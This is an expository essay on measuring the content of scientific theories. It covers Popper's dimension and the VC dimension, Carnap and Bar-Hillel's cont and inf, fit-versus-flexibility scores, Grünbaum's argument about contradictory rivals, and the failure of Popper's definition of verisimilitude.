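Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik (2009), in *Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory*, found that Popper's figures don't match his definition. Peter Turney had noticed the confusion in 1991. For a theory to have dimension *d*, the definition requires that no *d* points can refute it, however they are arranged. But three points in a straight line would refute the ellipse hypothesis, because no ellipse passes through all three, so its dimension is 2, not 5. The same is true of circles and parabolas, because a straight line crosses either of them at most twice. All three hypotheses therefore have dimension 2 by the strict definition, so it can't rank them.

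The circle, ellipse and parabola hypotheses still tie if we ignore perfect alignments, as perhaps we should, since no real measurement is exact. Corfield and colleagues worked out that the dimension of the ellipse hypothesis then rises to 3. Four points can still refute it if one lies well inside the triangle formed by the other three. That arrangement also refutes the parabola, and almost any four points refute the circle.

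We can recover Popper's numbers by counting the largest number of points that we can place so that some curve of the family fits them, and some curve still does after we nudge each point slightly in any direction. This number is 3 for circles, 4 for parabolas and 5 for ellipses. It measures how much a family of curves can accommodate in the most favorable arrangement, whereas the strict definition, based on how many points always fit, measures how soon an observer who picks the worst arrangement could refute the family.

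The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, from statistical learning theory, the mathematics behind much of machine learning, also depends on the most favourable arrangement. It applies to families of classifiers, which sort points into two classes labelled + and −. A family shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling them, some classifier in it gets all the labels right. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the family can shatter.

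A linear classifier in the plane draws a straight line and labels one side + and the other −. The family of such classifiers shatters the three corners of a triangle, because a suitable line exists for each of the eight possible labellings. It cannot shatter any set of four points. For example, no line separates one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair. The VC dimension is therefore 3. Popper's strict dimension is 2, because three points in a row labelled +, −, + are enough to refute the family.

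The two numbers serve different purposes. If a classifier does well on a large sample, we can use learning theory to work out how accurate it will probably be on new cases drawn independently from the same source. This guarantee depends on the sample size, the errors made on the sample and the VC dimension, and there is no guarantee if the VC dimension is infinite. It suits people who take data as it comes, whereas Popper's scientist looks for tests that the hypothesis might fail.

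Corfield and colleagues illustrate the difference with the claim that a flat surface can separate the women from the men in a population plotted by weight, height and waist size. The VC dimension here is 4, so some sets of four people could never refute the claim, whatever their sexes. But suppose we have found a woman of 60 kg, 160 cm and an 80 cm waist, and a man of 70 kg, 170 cm and 90 cm. We can then search for a woman of 80 kg, 180 cm and 100 cm. If we found her, the three would lie on a straight line with the man in the middle, and the claim would be false.

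Extending a theory to new cases also affects the two approaches differently. Popper counted wider scope as a gain in falsifiability, whereas it can raise the VC dimension but never lower it, because the added cases may form part of a larger set that the family can shatter.

More adjustable numbers do not always mean more flexibility, though they have so far. The standard counterexample is a family of classifiers with a single adjustable number *b*, which labels a point *x* as + if sin(*bx*) is positive and as − if it is negative. Popper regarded sine oscillations as simple, and an adjustable theory cannot have fewer than one parameter.

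Suppose we want the labels −, +, − at the points 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Here is a recipe:

1. Start with 1.
2. Add 10 if the first point should be −, 100 if the second should be −, and 1,000 if the third should be −. This gives 1 + 10 + 1,000 = 1,011.
3. Multiply by π to get *b*.

At the three points, *bx* equals 101.1π, 10.11π and 1.011π. The sine function repeats every 2π, so these values have the same sines as 1.1π, 0.11π and 1.011π. The sine is positive between 0 and π and negative between π and 2π, so the labels are −, +, −. The same recipe works for every other labelling, and for any number of points if we continue the sequence 0.1, 0.01, 0.001. The VC dimension of this one-parameter family is therefore infinite. One parameter is enough because it can have any number of digits, and each digit can store the label of a different point.

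Corfield and colleagues' claim that the family shatters any finite set of points is slightly too strong. No value of *b* gives the labels +, +, −, + at the points 1, 2, 3 and 4. To get + at 1 and 2, the angle *b* must lie between 0 and 90 degrees, ignoring full turns. The − at 3 narrows this to between 60 and 90 degrees. Then 4*b* lies between 240 and 360 degrees, where the sine is negative, so the label at 4 must be −. Popper's strict dimension for the family is therefore at most 3, although its VC dimension is infinite. A tester who can choose the points may refute the sine hypothesis with four of them, but may never refute it if the points are not theirs to choose.

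Corfield and colleagues suggest that Popper could rescue the count of parameters by limiting the precision with which anyone may specify *b*. That would work because it limits the number of digits, but it also shows that the number of parameters alone doesn't determine how much a hypothesis excludes. Conversely, support vector machines, a common type of classifier, can have a very large number of parameters and a low VC dimension. Counting parameters works well for lines, circles and ellipses, where each parameter only sets something like a centre or a width. For an unfamiliar formula, we have to check how flexible the parameters make it.

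### Content as improbability

Dimension takes only whole-number values, so many hypotheses tie. A finer measure would weigh the possibilities that a hypothesis excludes. *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (Carnap and Bar-Hillel, 1952) works out two such measures for simple languages that describe a finite number of things with a finite number of yes-or-no properties.

Their running example is a census of three people that records only whether each is male or female and young or old. This makes six yes-or-no facts and 2⁶ = 64 possible states of the community. The statement "*a* is a young man and *b* is a young woman" leaves open only the sex and age of *c*, so it permits 4 of the 64 states and excludes 60. In effect, Carnap and Bar-Hillel took the content of a statement to be the states it excludes. To turn this into a number, they gave each state a probability in advance of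 any evidence. If *p* is the total probability of the states that a statement permits, then:

- cont = 1 − *p*
- inf = −log₂ *p*

If all 64 states are equally probable, the statement about *a* and *b* has *p* = 4/64 = 1/16. Its cont is 15/16, and its inf is 4 bits, one for each of the four facts it settles. The next table gives the values for statements that settle one or more independent facts, each with a probability of 1/2.

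| Facts settled | *p* | cont | inf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 7/8 | 3 |
| 6 | 1/64 | 63/64 | 6 |

Cont and inf always rank statements in the same order, because both rise as *p* falls. They also agree with inclusion wherever inclusion gives a ranking, provided that every state has nonzero probability. They differ in how content adds up. If independent facts, each with probability 1/2, are added one at a time, the first raises cont by 1/2, the second by 1/4 and the third by 1/8, because each excludes half of what was still open. Carnap and Bar-Hillel found it implausible that a fact should add less content just because an unrelated fact came before it, so they introduced inf, which gives each of these facts one bit.

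But inf is also counterintuitive, because two reports can carry more information together than the sum of what they carry separately. Suppose an object must have exactly one of 64 equally probable properties. One report places it in a group of 32, and another places it in a different group of 32 that shares just one property with the first. Each report carries 1 bit, but together they identify the property exactly and carry 6 bits, three times the sum of the two. Carnap and Bar-Hillel concluded that our intuitions about amounts of information conflict and that we need both measures.

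A contradiction permits no states, so its *p* is 0, its cont is 1 and its inf is infinite. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this and called a contradiction "too informative to be true." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005), many philosophers have found this hard to accept, and Luciano Floridi responded by requiring that information be true. That requirement doesn't help someone choosing which hypothesis to test, because they don't yet know which ones are true. Floridi did allow that false statements can be informative. The encyclopedia gives the example of a caterer who will have 200 guests. "There will be 201" is false, but it would help the caterer more than the true statement "there will be between 100 and 200".

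Assigning *p* is harder. Suppose the hypothesis is that all ten birds in a group are white. If we give equal probability to every combination of white and non-white birds, the hypothesis has a probability of 1/2¹⁰ = 1/1,024 and an inf of 10 bits. If we instead give equal probability to each possible number of white birds from 0 to 10, an assumption that Popper traced to Laplace, the hypothesis has a probability of 1/11 and an inf of about 3.5 bits.

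Giving every combination equal probability, which may seem the more neutral choice, treats the birds as unrelated. After seeing nine white birds, we would still give the tenth an even chance of being white, whereas on Laplace's assumption the chance would be 10/11. Carnap and Bar-Hillel thought that a method that rules out learning from experience was unacceptable for science in general, though it made calculations easy. So before we can measure how much "all the birds are white" tells us, we have to decide how much the color of one bird tells us about the color of another, which looks like a question about birds that logic doesn't answer.

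### When every law has probability zero

As the number of birds grows, both 1/2ⁿ and 1/(n + 1) shrink towards zero. A universal law covers an unlimited number of cases, and Popper concluded that in an infinite universe every such law has probability zero. If so, every law has a cont of 1 and an infinite inf. "All planets move in circles" entails "all planets move in ellipses", yet both get the same score, and so does a contradiction. Worrall called this measure of content pretty obviously hopeless for Popper's purposes, because it implies that content did not increase when physicists moved from Newton's theory to Einstein's or when astronomers added Neptune.

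Popper knew about the problem and proposed a way around it, which he called the fine structure of content. The idea is to compare the two laws in a finite universe and see whether their order stays the same as the universe gets larger. If the sky is a huge chessboard, an orbit is a chain of squares. However small the squares are, more chains are roughly elliptical than roughly circular, so the circle law is the less probable of the two on every sufficiently large board. Popper proposed keeping this order for the infinite universe, even though both probabilities are zero there.

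On such a board, a family of curves with more free parameters contains more chains, so the fine structure again depends on dimension. In a 1967 note, Popper suggested measuring content by 1/(*d* + 1), where *d* is the dimension. This gives 1/4 for the circle, 1/5 for the parabola and 1/6 for the ellipse. These numbers are only as reliable as the definition of *d*, and Worrall thought Popper never came close to analysing dimension satisfactorily.

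Others denied that laws have probability zero. In 1921, Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed listing the possible laws from simplest to most complex and giving them decreasing probabilities. For example, the probabilities could be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1 even though each is above zero. Like Popper, they counted a law as simpler if it had fewer adjustable parameters, but he did not consider simpler laws more probable, as they did.

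Popper raised two objections. First, there are infinitely many laws with a single parameter, such as y = ax, y = ax² and y = ax³, so Jeffreys could not give them all the same positive probability, as he wanted to. This is correct, but he could have given them decreasing probabilities too. Second, the circle law entails the ellipse law, so it cannot be more probable than the ellipse law. This is also correct, but Jeffreys could compare circles with non-circular ellipses. Neither of those hypotheses entails the other, so the rules of probability don't determine which is more probable. Popper insisted that the non-circular ellipses are, because they cover more of the possibilities. This assumes that every possibility has the same weight, which Wrinch and Jeffreys rejected.

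So laws have probability zero only under some ways of weighting the possibilities, and people can choose others. But if the laws on the list have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the simplest has a cont of 1/2 and the tenth has a cont of 1,023/1,024. Cont would then rank the simplest laws lowest in content, when Popper wanted it to rank them highest.

### Measurable quantities have no natural scale

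Popper objected that a single numerical scale for all hypotheses is arbitrary. His objection applies most clearly to hypotheses about measurable quantities, such as his example "All adult men are more than two feet high". To measure how much this excludes, we need a way to compare the excluded range of heights with the permitted range, and logic doesn't provide one.

A square field shows how much can depend on the choice. Suppose we know that its sides are at most 2 kilometres long, and consider two hypotheses:

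- A: the sides are longer than 1 kilometre.
- B: the sides are shorter than 1.1 kilometres.

If we spread probability evenly over the possible lengths, A excludes 50% of the possibilities and B excludes 45%, so A has more content. But we could equally well describe the field by its area, which is at most 4 square kilometres, and spread probability evenly over the possible areas. A then excludes areas up to 1 square kilometre, which is 25% of the range, and B excludes areas above 1.21 square kilometres, which is about 70%. B now has more content, although the hypotheses and the facts are the same.

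Inclusion avoids this trouble because it never compares the sizes of two ranges, but that also means it can't rank A against B. Carnap and Bar-Hillel avoided the trouble by leaving lengths, masses and other measurable quantities out of their languages, which therefore can't express most of physics. Anyone who wants to assign a number to an ordinary scientific hypothesis has to choose a scale and defend it. This is easier for a particular experiment than for science as a whole, because experimenters often know in advance which results are possible.

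### Fit and flexibility in experiments

In *How Persuasive Is a Good Fit?* (2000), the psychologists Seth Roberts and Harold Pashler argued that we learn very little from a theory's fit to the data until we know what the theory could not have fitted. For example, a model of memory with several adjustable parameters might closely match the percentage of words that people recall after one day, two days and a week. If the model can match any curve that goes down, we learn from its fit only that people forgot more as time passed.

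Roberts and Pashler wanted researchers to show which results a theory rules out and how firmly the data rule them out. Very noisy measurements may agree with both the theory and most of what it forbids. They also required that some of the excluded results be plausible beforehand. The memory model rules out people recalling more words each day without further study, but hardly anyone expected that, so the model gets little credit for excluding it.

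The economist Reinhard Selten combined fit and exclusion in a single score in *Properties of a Measure of Predictive Success* (1991). The score applies to theories that predict a region of the outcome space. It is *r* − *a*, where the hit rate *r* is the share of observations that fall inside the region and the area *a* is the share of the outcome space that the region covers. A theory whose region covers 20% of the space and contains 90% of the observations scores 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. A theory whose region covers 60% of the space and contains all the observations scores 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the first theory ranks higher despite its misses. A theory that permits every outcome scores 1 − 1 = 0, and a region chosen at random also scores 0 on average.

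If all outcomes have equal weight, 1 − *a* is the theory's cont. Selten's score then equals (1 − *a*) − (1 − *r*), which is the theory's cont minus its rate of misses. Popper would have said that observations refuted the first theory, since one in ten fell outside its region. Under Selten's score, enough precision can outweigh misses, which seems reasonable for theories of human behaviour, where exceptions are normal.

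Dividing *r* by *a*, instead of subtracting, can favor a theory that is usually wrong. A theory that covers 1% of the space and catches 10% of the observations would get a ratio of 10, against 4.5 for the theory that catches 90%. Subtraction gives the first theory only 0.09. Selten's score still needs a way to measure area, so it is open to the problem of the square field. It also gives full credit for excluding outcomes that nobody expected, which Roberts and Pashler would not.

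Many theories don't predict a region at all. They contain parameters, and researchers adjust these until the theory comes as close as possible to the data. For such cases, Drew Fudenberg, Wayne Gao and Annie Liang proposed a measure of restrictiveness in *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?* (2020). It works roughly as follows:

1. Declare a class of possible data sets. An economist studying gambles might admit only those in which people prefer more money to less.
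2. Generate many artificial data sets at random from this class.
3. Fit the theory to each one as well as possible and record the remaining error.
4. Divide the average error by that of a simple baseline model.

A restrictiveness near 0 means the theory can fit almost anything in the class, and a value near 1 means it fits the artificial data hardly better than the baseline does. If the average error is 10 for the baseline and 2 for the theory, the theory's restrictiveness is 0.2. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang then compare this figure with how well the theory fits real data. The ideal theory fits the real data well and the artificial data badly.

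They found that some economic models with only a few parameters are very flexible, as the sine family is. Restrictiveness measures flexibility directly, so it doesn't matter how many parameters a theory has or what they do. But researchers have to choose the class of data sets, how to draw from it, the measure of error and the baseline. The choice of class partly meets Roberts and Pashler's demand, since a theory gets no credit for failing to fit data outside the class.

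### How Bayesian evidence rewards exclusion

Bayesian statisticians reach a similar conclusion without adding a separate term for content. They compare two hypotheses by how probable each one made the observed result.

Suppose a ticket numbered from 1 to 100 came from one of two machines. The first machine prints only 7 and 8, equally often. The second prints every number from 1 to 50, equally often. The ticket's number is 7. This result had a probability of 1/2 if the ticket came from the first machine and 1/50 if it came from the second, so the evidence favours the first machine by 25 to 1. If we had thought the second machine ten times as likely as the first beforehand, we should now think the first is 2.5 times as likely as the second. After three tickets from the same machine, all of them 7 or 8, the evidence favours the first machine by 25³, or 15,625, to 1. But a single ticket with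 the number 30 would rule out the first machine.

This doesn't conflict with the rule that a statement is never more probable than one it entails, because neither claim about the machines entails the other. Each is a claim about which machine printed the ticket and how often that machine prints each number.

The frequencies matter as much as the exclusions. A third machine might print 7 on 45% of its tickets, 8 on another 45%, and spread the remaining 10% over the other numbers up to 50. It excludes exactly the same numbers as the second machine, but after a 7 the first machine's advantage over it is only 0.5 to 0.45, or about 1.1 to 1. The Bayesian reward goes to hypotheses that concentrate probability on what happens. Excluding many outcomes forces a hypothesis to concentrate its probability on the rest, but a hypothesis can also do this without excluding anything. Popper's hypotheses only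 rule out outcomes, so someone has to assign probabilities to the permitted ones before the calculation can start.

The same reasoning penalises adjustable parameters. Suppose a theory has a dial with 50 settings, and each setting predicts a different number with certainty. Once we have seen a 7, we can turn the dial to the setting that predicts 7 and get a perfect fit. A Bayesian averages the probability of a 7 over all the settings, weighting each by how probable it seemed beforehand. If all 50 were equally probable, the 7 had a probability of 1/50 under the theory, no better than under the second machine. With 500 equally probable settings that each predict a different result, the probability falls to 1/500, though the fit is still perfect. The penalty therefore depends on how widely we spread our probabilities over the settings before seeing the data, and two statisticians with the same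 theory and data can disagree about that.

Popper rejected the Bayesian aim of making hypotheses probable, but his later account of support uses the same kind of comparison. If a law has probability zero, no observation can raise that probability. He therefore counted an observation as supporting a law if the law makes the observation more probable than it would otherwise be. A law that entails an observation gives it a probability of 1, so the law gains support whenever the observation was not already certain. The ratio of 25 to 1 can also be calculated for two hypotheses that both have probability zero, but a Bayesian who assigns them zero cannot use it as a reason to believe either one.

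## Rivals that contradict each other

Popper held that physics gained content when Einstein's theory of gravitation replaced Newton's. The two theories contradict each other, as a major new theory and its predecessor usually do. In 1976, the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum argued in three papers that Popper's comparisons of content fail for such pairs, which are the pairs that most need ranking.

A die roll shows the difficulty. "It is 1" excludes five outcomes and "it is even" excludes only three, but those three include 1, which "it is 1" permits. When two hypotheses contradict each other, each excludes every outcome that would make the other true. So if each is self-consistent, neither one's set of excluded outcomes can contain the other's.

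### Grünbaum's argument

Let N be Newton's theory and E Einstein's. For logical content, the class of non-tautological consequences, the argument that Worrall reconstructs from Grünbaum's papers runs as follows:

1. N and E are each consistent, but they cannot both be true.
2. If N is true, E is false, so N entails not-E.
3. Since E is consistent, not-E is not a tautology, so it belongs to the logical content of N.
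4. If the logical content of E included all of N's, E would entail not-E too.
5. A theory that entails its own negation is inconsistent, and E is consistent.

So E's logical content does not include N's. The same argument with E and N swapped shows that N's does not include E's. The argument uses no physics beyond the fact that the theories conflict, so it applies to any two consistent theories that contradict each other.

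A theory's informative content is the class of all statements incompatible with it. Comparing informative content gives the same result with a shorter argument. E is incompatible with N, so E belongs to N's informative content. If E's informative content included all of N's, it would include E, and E would be incompatible with itself.

For empirical content, the argument also needs the premise that the two theories disagree about something observable, because a theory of gravitation is not a basic statement. They disagree about the orbit of Mercury, whose closest point to the Sun shifts slowly from one orbit to the next. Given the masses and positions of the known planets, Newton's theory implies a shift of about 532 arcseconds per century, where an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree. Einstein's theory implies about 43 arcseconds more. An observed shift of 575 arcseconds would refute only Newton's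 theory, and a shift of 532 would refute only Einstein's, so neither theory's potential falsifiers include all of the other's.

Without that premise, the empirical content of one hypothesis can include that of another that contradicts it. "All ravens are black" contradicts "there are white ravens", but the second has no potential falsifiers, so the first excludes everything the second does and more. Grünbaum's conclusion about empirical content therefore holds for rivals that make conflicting predictions from the same starting conditions, which still covers most of the choices scientists face.

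Popper also spoke of a theory's problem content, which Worrall takes to be the set of questions formed by putting "is it the case that" in front of each of the theory's consequences. Since each question pairs with one consequence, problem content fails for the same reason as logical content. For example, "Is it the case that Einstein's theory is false?" belongs to the problem content of N but not of E.

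The argument applies to small revisions, such as the Neptune repair, as well as to revolutions. Grünbaum suggested that Popper went wrong by picturing such a repair as adding a statement, when in fact it replaces one.

### Counting the questions a theory answers

As a last resort, Popper compared theories by their problem content, which is the set of questions they answer, whatever the answers are. Two rivals can both answer "where will Mars be at midnight on 1 March?" and give different positions. Popper claimed that Einstein's theory answers every question that Newton's does, and more. It is odd to leave "is Einstein's theory false?" out of the problem content of Einstein's theory, because the theory implies that the answer is no.

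Grünbaum disputed this in *Can a Theory Answer More Questions Than One of Its Rivals?* One difficulty is that many questions presuppose something a rival theory denies. An example is "why does a lone planet retrace exactly the same ellipse forever?" In Newton's theory, the answer is that an attraction that weakens with the square of the distance produces a closed ellipse. In Einstein's theory, the ellipse slowly turns, so the question has a false premise, and pointing that out does not answer it.

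Scientists have lost answers before by adopting a new theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* describes an example from the historian Thomas Kuhn. Followers of Aristotle and Descartes expected any theory of motion to explain why pieces of matter attract each other. Newton's theory did not, and many of them rejected it for that reason. Once physicists had accepted Newton's theory, they treated the question as illegitimate until general relativity answered it.

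Worrall preferred to treat a false presupposition as a reason to answer "no", so that a person who has never smoked can truthfully answer "no" to "have you stopped smoking?" But he thought this only brings question content closer to problem content, and he agreed with Grünbaum's conclusion.

We can check whether yes-or-no questions help. Suppose a theory answers "is it the case that *a*?" if it entails either *a* or not-*a*. Take a statement that Einstein's theory leaves open, such as "it rained in Vienna at noon on 1 May 1900", and ask whether it is the case that Newton's theory is true or it rained in Vienna then, or both.

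- Newton's theory entails that the answer is yes, because it entails its own truth.
- Einstein's theory entails that Newton's is false, so the answer depends on the rain, about which it implies nothing.

Newton's theory therefore answers a question that Einstein's doesn't, and Einstein's answers a similar question that Newton's doesn't. Only a theory that answered every question could avoid this. Popper could hardly object to the artificial "or", because in *Unended Quest* he used statements of the form "*t* or *a* or both" to show that every theory *t* has infinitely many consequences.

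A follower of Popper could still restrict the comparison to questions that physicists ask. Contradictory theories would then be comparable, but the ranking would depend on who drew up the list of questions. Einstein's theory would also gain less than one might expect, because Newton's theory can answer the same question, even if wrongly. For example, Einstein's theory implies that a clock on a mountain runs very slightly faster than one in the valley, while Newton's implies no difference, since it treats time as passing at the same rate everywhere. Worrall doubted that we have any clear sense that Einstein's theory has more content than Newton's, as opposed to more correct content.

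### Comparing a theory with a counterpart of its rival

Worrall therefore started from an older pair of theories where the gain in content seems obvious. Galileo's law of fall covers bodies dropped near the ground, and Kepler's laws cover the planets. Newton's theory covers both and everything else that has mass, and it explains why projectiles and planets move as they do. Yet it contradicts both sets of laws. Galileo's law makes the acceleration of a falling body constant, but in Newton's theory it grows slightly as the body nears the centre of the Earth. Newton's theory also implies that planets don't follow the exact ellipses of Kepler's laws, because they attract one another.

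Worrall's solution draws on the work of John Watkins, a defender of Popper who had debated Grünbaum. In *Science and Scepticism* (1984), Watkins developed comparative measures of theories' testable content. The idea is that Newton's theory does not entail Galileo's law, but does entail a counterpart that is indistinguishable from it by measurement.

To see how close the counterpart is, ignore air resistance and every pull except the Earth's. In Newton's theory, the acceleration of a falling body is then

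a = G·m / r²

where G is a constant, m is the mass of the Earth and r is the body's distance from the Earth's centre. Now drop a ball from a tower 56 metres high, about the height of the Leaning Tower of Pisa:

1. At the foot of the tower, r is the Earth's radius, about 6,371,000 metres. At the top it is 6,371,056 metres.
2. The acceleration at the top divided by the acceleration at the foot is (6,371,000 / 6,371,056)², or about 0.999982.
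3. The acceleration therefore varies by about 1.8 parts in 100,000 during the fall. If it is 9.8 metres per second squared at the foot, it is about 9.7998 at the top.

The fall takes about 3.4 seconds at a constant acceleration of 9.8 m/s². Newton's formula gives a time about 25 millionths of a second longer, a difference no clock in Galileo's day could have detected.

Galileo's law (G) contradicts the Newtonian statement about falls from such towers (G′), so Grünbaum's argument still applies to G itself. But Newton's theory entails G′ and much more, so it has more content than G′ by inclusion. G′ doesn't entail Newton's theory, because a law about falling bodies entails nothing resembling a theory that also covers planets and moons.

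At a stated precision of measurement, hypothesis x has more content than hypothesis y if x entails a counterpart of y that nobody could distinguish from y at that precision, and y entails no such counterpart of x.

The rule also applies to Kepler's laws. In Newton's theory, the pulls of the other planets turn Mercury's ellipse by only 532 arcseconds (about 0.15 degrees) per century.

Sometimes a theory's equations carry over unchanged into a later theory that contradicts it. Augustin Fresnel explained light as vibrations in the ether, an elastic solid that he supposed filled all of space. James Clerk Maxwell's later theory, in its mature form, had no such solid and treated light as a disturbance in electric and magnetic fields. But Fresnel's equations for how much light a surface such as glass reflects and how much it lets through also follow from Maxwell's theory. The symbols that stood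 for the movement of ether particles now stand for the strength of the fields. Unlike Fresnel's theory, Maxwell's also covers the invisible parts of the spectrum and connects light to electricity.

Worrall saw the step from Newton to Einstein as a mixture of these cases. Symbols such as those for mass and time change meaning, and Einstein's equations approach Newton's but never match them exactly.

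The rule also ranks the parabola and ellipse hypotheses about comets, which inclusion could not rank because no parabola is an ellipse. A long enough ellipse will follow a parabola as closely as we like over any stretch that astronomers can observe. "The comet moves in a parabola" therefore entails "the comet's observed path is within measurement error of some ellipse", which no measurement could distinguish from the ellipse hypothesis. The ellipse hypothesis does not entail a near-parabola in the same way, because it also permits small, nearly circular orbits, which match no parabola. So the parabola hypothesis ranks higher, as it did when Popper counted free parameters. The circle and parabola hypotheses remain unranked, since a whole circle looks nothing like a parabola.

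### What the repair costs

Ranking by inclusion requires only logic, but the counterpart rule also requires a decision about how precisely we are measuring. Modern gravimeters can detect the decrease in gravity over one metre of height, about 3 parts in 10 million. At that precision, Newton's theory no longer entails anything indistinguishable from Galileo's law over a 56-metre tower, so the rule leaves the two unranked. A reasonable choice is the precision of the tests that the older theory passed, since we want its successor to account for those successes. But then the ranking depends on the history of instruments as well as on the theories.

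We also have to state which cases a close counterpart covers. An object dropped from a height of 400 kilometres starts with an acceleration about 11% lower than at the ground, so Galileo's law has no close counterpart there. Einstein's theory entails a close counterpart of Newton's for most of the solar system, but not for Mercury, where astronomers had detected an extra shift in the orbit decades before Einstein explained it.

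The case of light calls for a different judgement. If we care about what light consists of, Maxwell's theory keeps nothing of Fresnel's, because Fresnel's has an elastic solid and Maxwell's doesn't. The two are close only if equations matter more than what they describe. Worrall was happy to accept this because, as a structural realist, he thinks mature science tends to get the structure of the world right even when it is wrong about what the world contains.

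The philosopher Paul Feyerabend would have objected to an earlier step in the argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that nobody can define Newton's concepts of mass, length and time in relativity's terms, or connect the two sets of concepts by a correct empirical statement. If he was right, it is unclear whether the theories contradict each other, since a contradiction requires one theory to deny what the other asserts. We could still compare the positions each theory predicts for Mercury, and the counterpart rule needs only that comparison if we apply it just to measurements.

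The rule also inherits the problem of tacking, since Newton's theory joined to "all swans are white" entails the same counterpart of Galileo's law.

### Closeness to the truth

Counterparts let us compare how close two theories are to each other. Popper also wanted to compare how close theories are to the truth. He expected even our best theories to turn out false, and if all false theories were equally bad, replacing one with another would achieve nothing. But some falsehoods seem better than others. For example, the solar system has eight planets, so "there are nine" is closer to the truth than "there are nine billion" (*Truthlikeness*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001).

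Around 1960, Popper proposed a definition of this closeness, which he called verisimilitude. A theory A is closer to the truth than a theory B if:

- every true consequence of B is also a consequence of A;
- every false consequence of A is also a consequence of B; and
- A has a true consequence that B lacks, or B has a false consequence that A lacks.

A can now drop B's mistakes instead of entailing everything B does, but Grünbaum's problem remains if Newton's theory and Einstein's are both false. Newton's theory contradicts Einstein's, so it entails that Einstein's is false. That consequence is true, and Einstein's theory does not entail it. Einstein's theory therefore does not count as closer to the truth than Newton's, and by the same reasoning Newton's does not count as closer than Einstein's.

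In 1974, Pavel Tichý and David Miller, the defender of logical content discussed earlier, independently proved the stronger result that, by Popper's definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than any other, whether or not the two contradict each other. In *Popper on Truthlikeness*, Oddie (1986) points to a 1974 paper by John Harris and notes that Carl Hempel proved a slightly more restricted version in 1970 but never published it.

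Oddie and Cevolani (2022), in *Why Popper’s definition of truthlikeness fails*, give the proof in two parts. Let A and B be false, and let *f* be a false consequence of A.

Suppose first that A has a true consequence *a* that B lacks. A entails both *a* and *f*, so it entails "*a* and *f*", which is false because *f* is false. B does not entail "*a* and *f*", since it would then entail *a*. A therefore has a false consequence that B lacks, which the definition rules out.

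Suppose instead that B has a false consequence *g* that A lacks. The statement "not-*f* or *g*" is true, because *f* is false, and B entails it, because B entails *g*. If A also entailed it, A would entail *g*, because A entails *f*. B therefore has a true consequence that A lacks, which the definition also forbids.

So A cannot gain a truth without gaining a falsehood, and cannot shed a falsehood without losing a truth. A weather forecast makes this easier to see. Suppose it is in fact hot, rainy and windy. Forecast A is "cold, rainy and windy" and forecast B is "cold, dry and still". A looks clearly better, since it makes one mistake and B makes three. But take *f* to be "it is cold", *a* to be "it is rainy" and *g* to be "it is dry":

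| Statement | True? | Follows from A? | Follows from B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is rainy | Yes | Yes | No |
| It is cold and rainy | No | Yes | No |
| It is dry | No | No | Yes |
| It is hot or dry | Yes | No | Yes |

Only A entails the falsehood "it is cold and rainy", and only B entails the truth "it is hot or dry". Either is enough to stop A from ranking above B.

Under this definition, a false theory can also never be closer to the truth than a true one. Every false theory has false consequences and a true one has none, so Newton's theory cannot be closer to the truth than the tautology "it will rain or not rain here tomorrow".

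Comparing only the true consequences of theories, as Popper was tempted to do, doesn't work either, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Of two false theories, the logically stronger one would then count as closer to the truth. "There are nine planets, and all of them are made of green cheese" would count as closer to the truth than "there are nine planets". Anyone who knew that a theory was false could improve it by adding any claim that did not already follow from it. Popper eventually responded that closeness to the truth did not need a precise formal definition, as Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (2)* (2025) recounts.

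### Replacements for Popper's definition

Other philosophers kept looking for a way to measure how close a theory is to the truth. Some still compare theories by content and truth value, but treat a theory as the set of possibilities it permits, and the truth as another such set. They measure the distance between the two by the possibilities that belong to only one of them. This measure has trouble with simple errors. "There are ten planets" and "there are ten billion planets" each permit a single, wrong number, so if we weight all numbers equally, the measure puts them equally far from the truth.

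Others count only some of a theory's consequences, much as Gemes did to stop evidence for one claim from supporting an unrelated one. In the simplest version, only basic claims such as "it is rainy" or "it is not windy" count. Forecast A then has two true consequences and one false one, while all three of B's are false. The artificial combinations in the table are no longer counted. But "it is hot or rainy" entails no basic claim, so this version treats it like a tautology, even though it excludes cold, dry weather. Gerhard Schurz and Paul Weingartner avoid this by also counting certain "or" statements.

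Tichý and Risto Hilpinen started instead from the similarity between possible situations. The weather example has eight possible situations, and we can measure how far each is from the actual one by counting the conditions on which they differ. If a statement permits several situations, one option is to average their distances. "Hot, rainy and still" is false and has a distance of 1, while a tautology permits all eight situations and has an average distance of 1.5. So a false statement can now be closer to the truth than a true one.

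Under averaging, a true theory can also exclude more than another without counting as closer to the truth. "It is hot or dry" is true and excludes two of the eight situations, yet its average distance is 1.5, the same as the tautology's. The two excluded situations are both cold and rainy, one windy and one still. Their distances are 1 and 2, which also average 1.5, so removing them leaves the overall average unchanged. Popper wanted the stronger of two true theories always to be closer to the truth. Someone who shares that view will reject averaging, and Ilkka Niiniluoto proposed a measure that meets Popper's requirement by giving separate credit for strength.

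Oddie (2013), in *The content, consequence and likeness approaches to verisimilitude*, proved that adding the requirements of either the content or the consequence approach to a strong version of the likeness approach brings back the defect in Popper's definition. Combining the best features of all three therefore has a serious drawback. Oddie also found that the requirements of the content approach alone leave closeness to the truth underdetermined.

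Miller's main objection to measuring likeness was that it depends on vocabulary. Let "minnesotan" weather be weather that is hot if and only if it is rainy, and let "arizonan" weather be hot if and only if it is windy. We can describe all eight situations by stating whether each is hot, minnesotan and arizonan. The actual weather, which is hot, rainy and windy, has all three of these properties. But the number of mistakes in a forecast changes:

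| Forecast | Mistakes about hot, rainy, windy | Mistakes about hot, minnesotan, arizonan |
|---|---|---|
| Cold, rainy and windy | 1 | 3 |
| Cold, dry and windy | 2 | 2 |
| Cold, dry and still | 3 | 1 |

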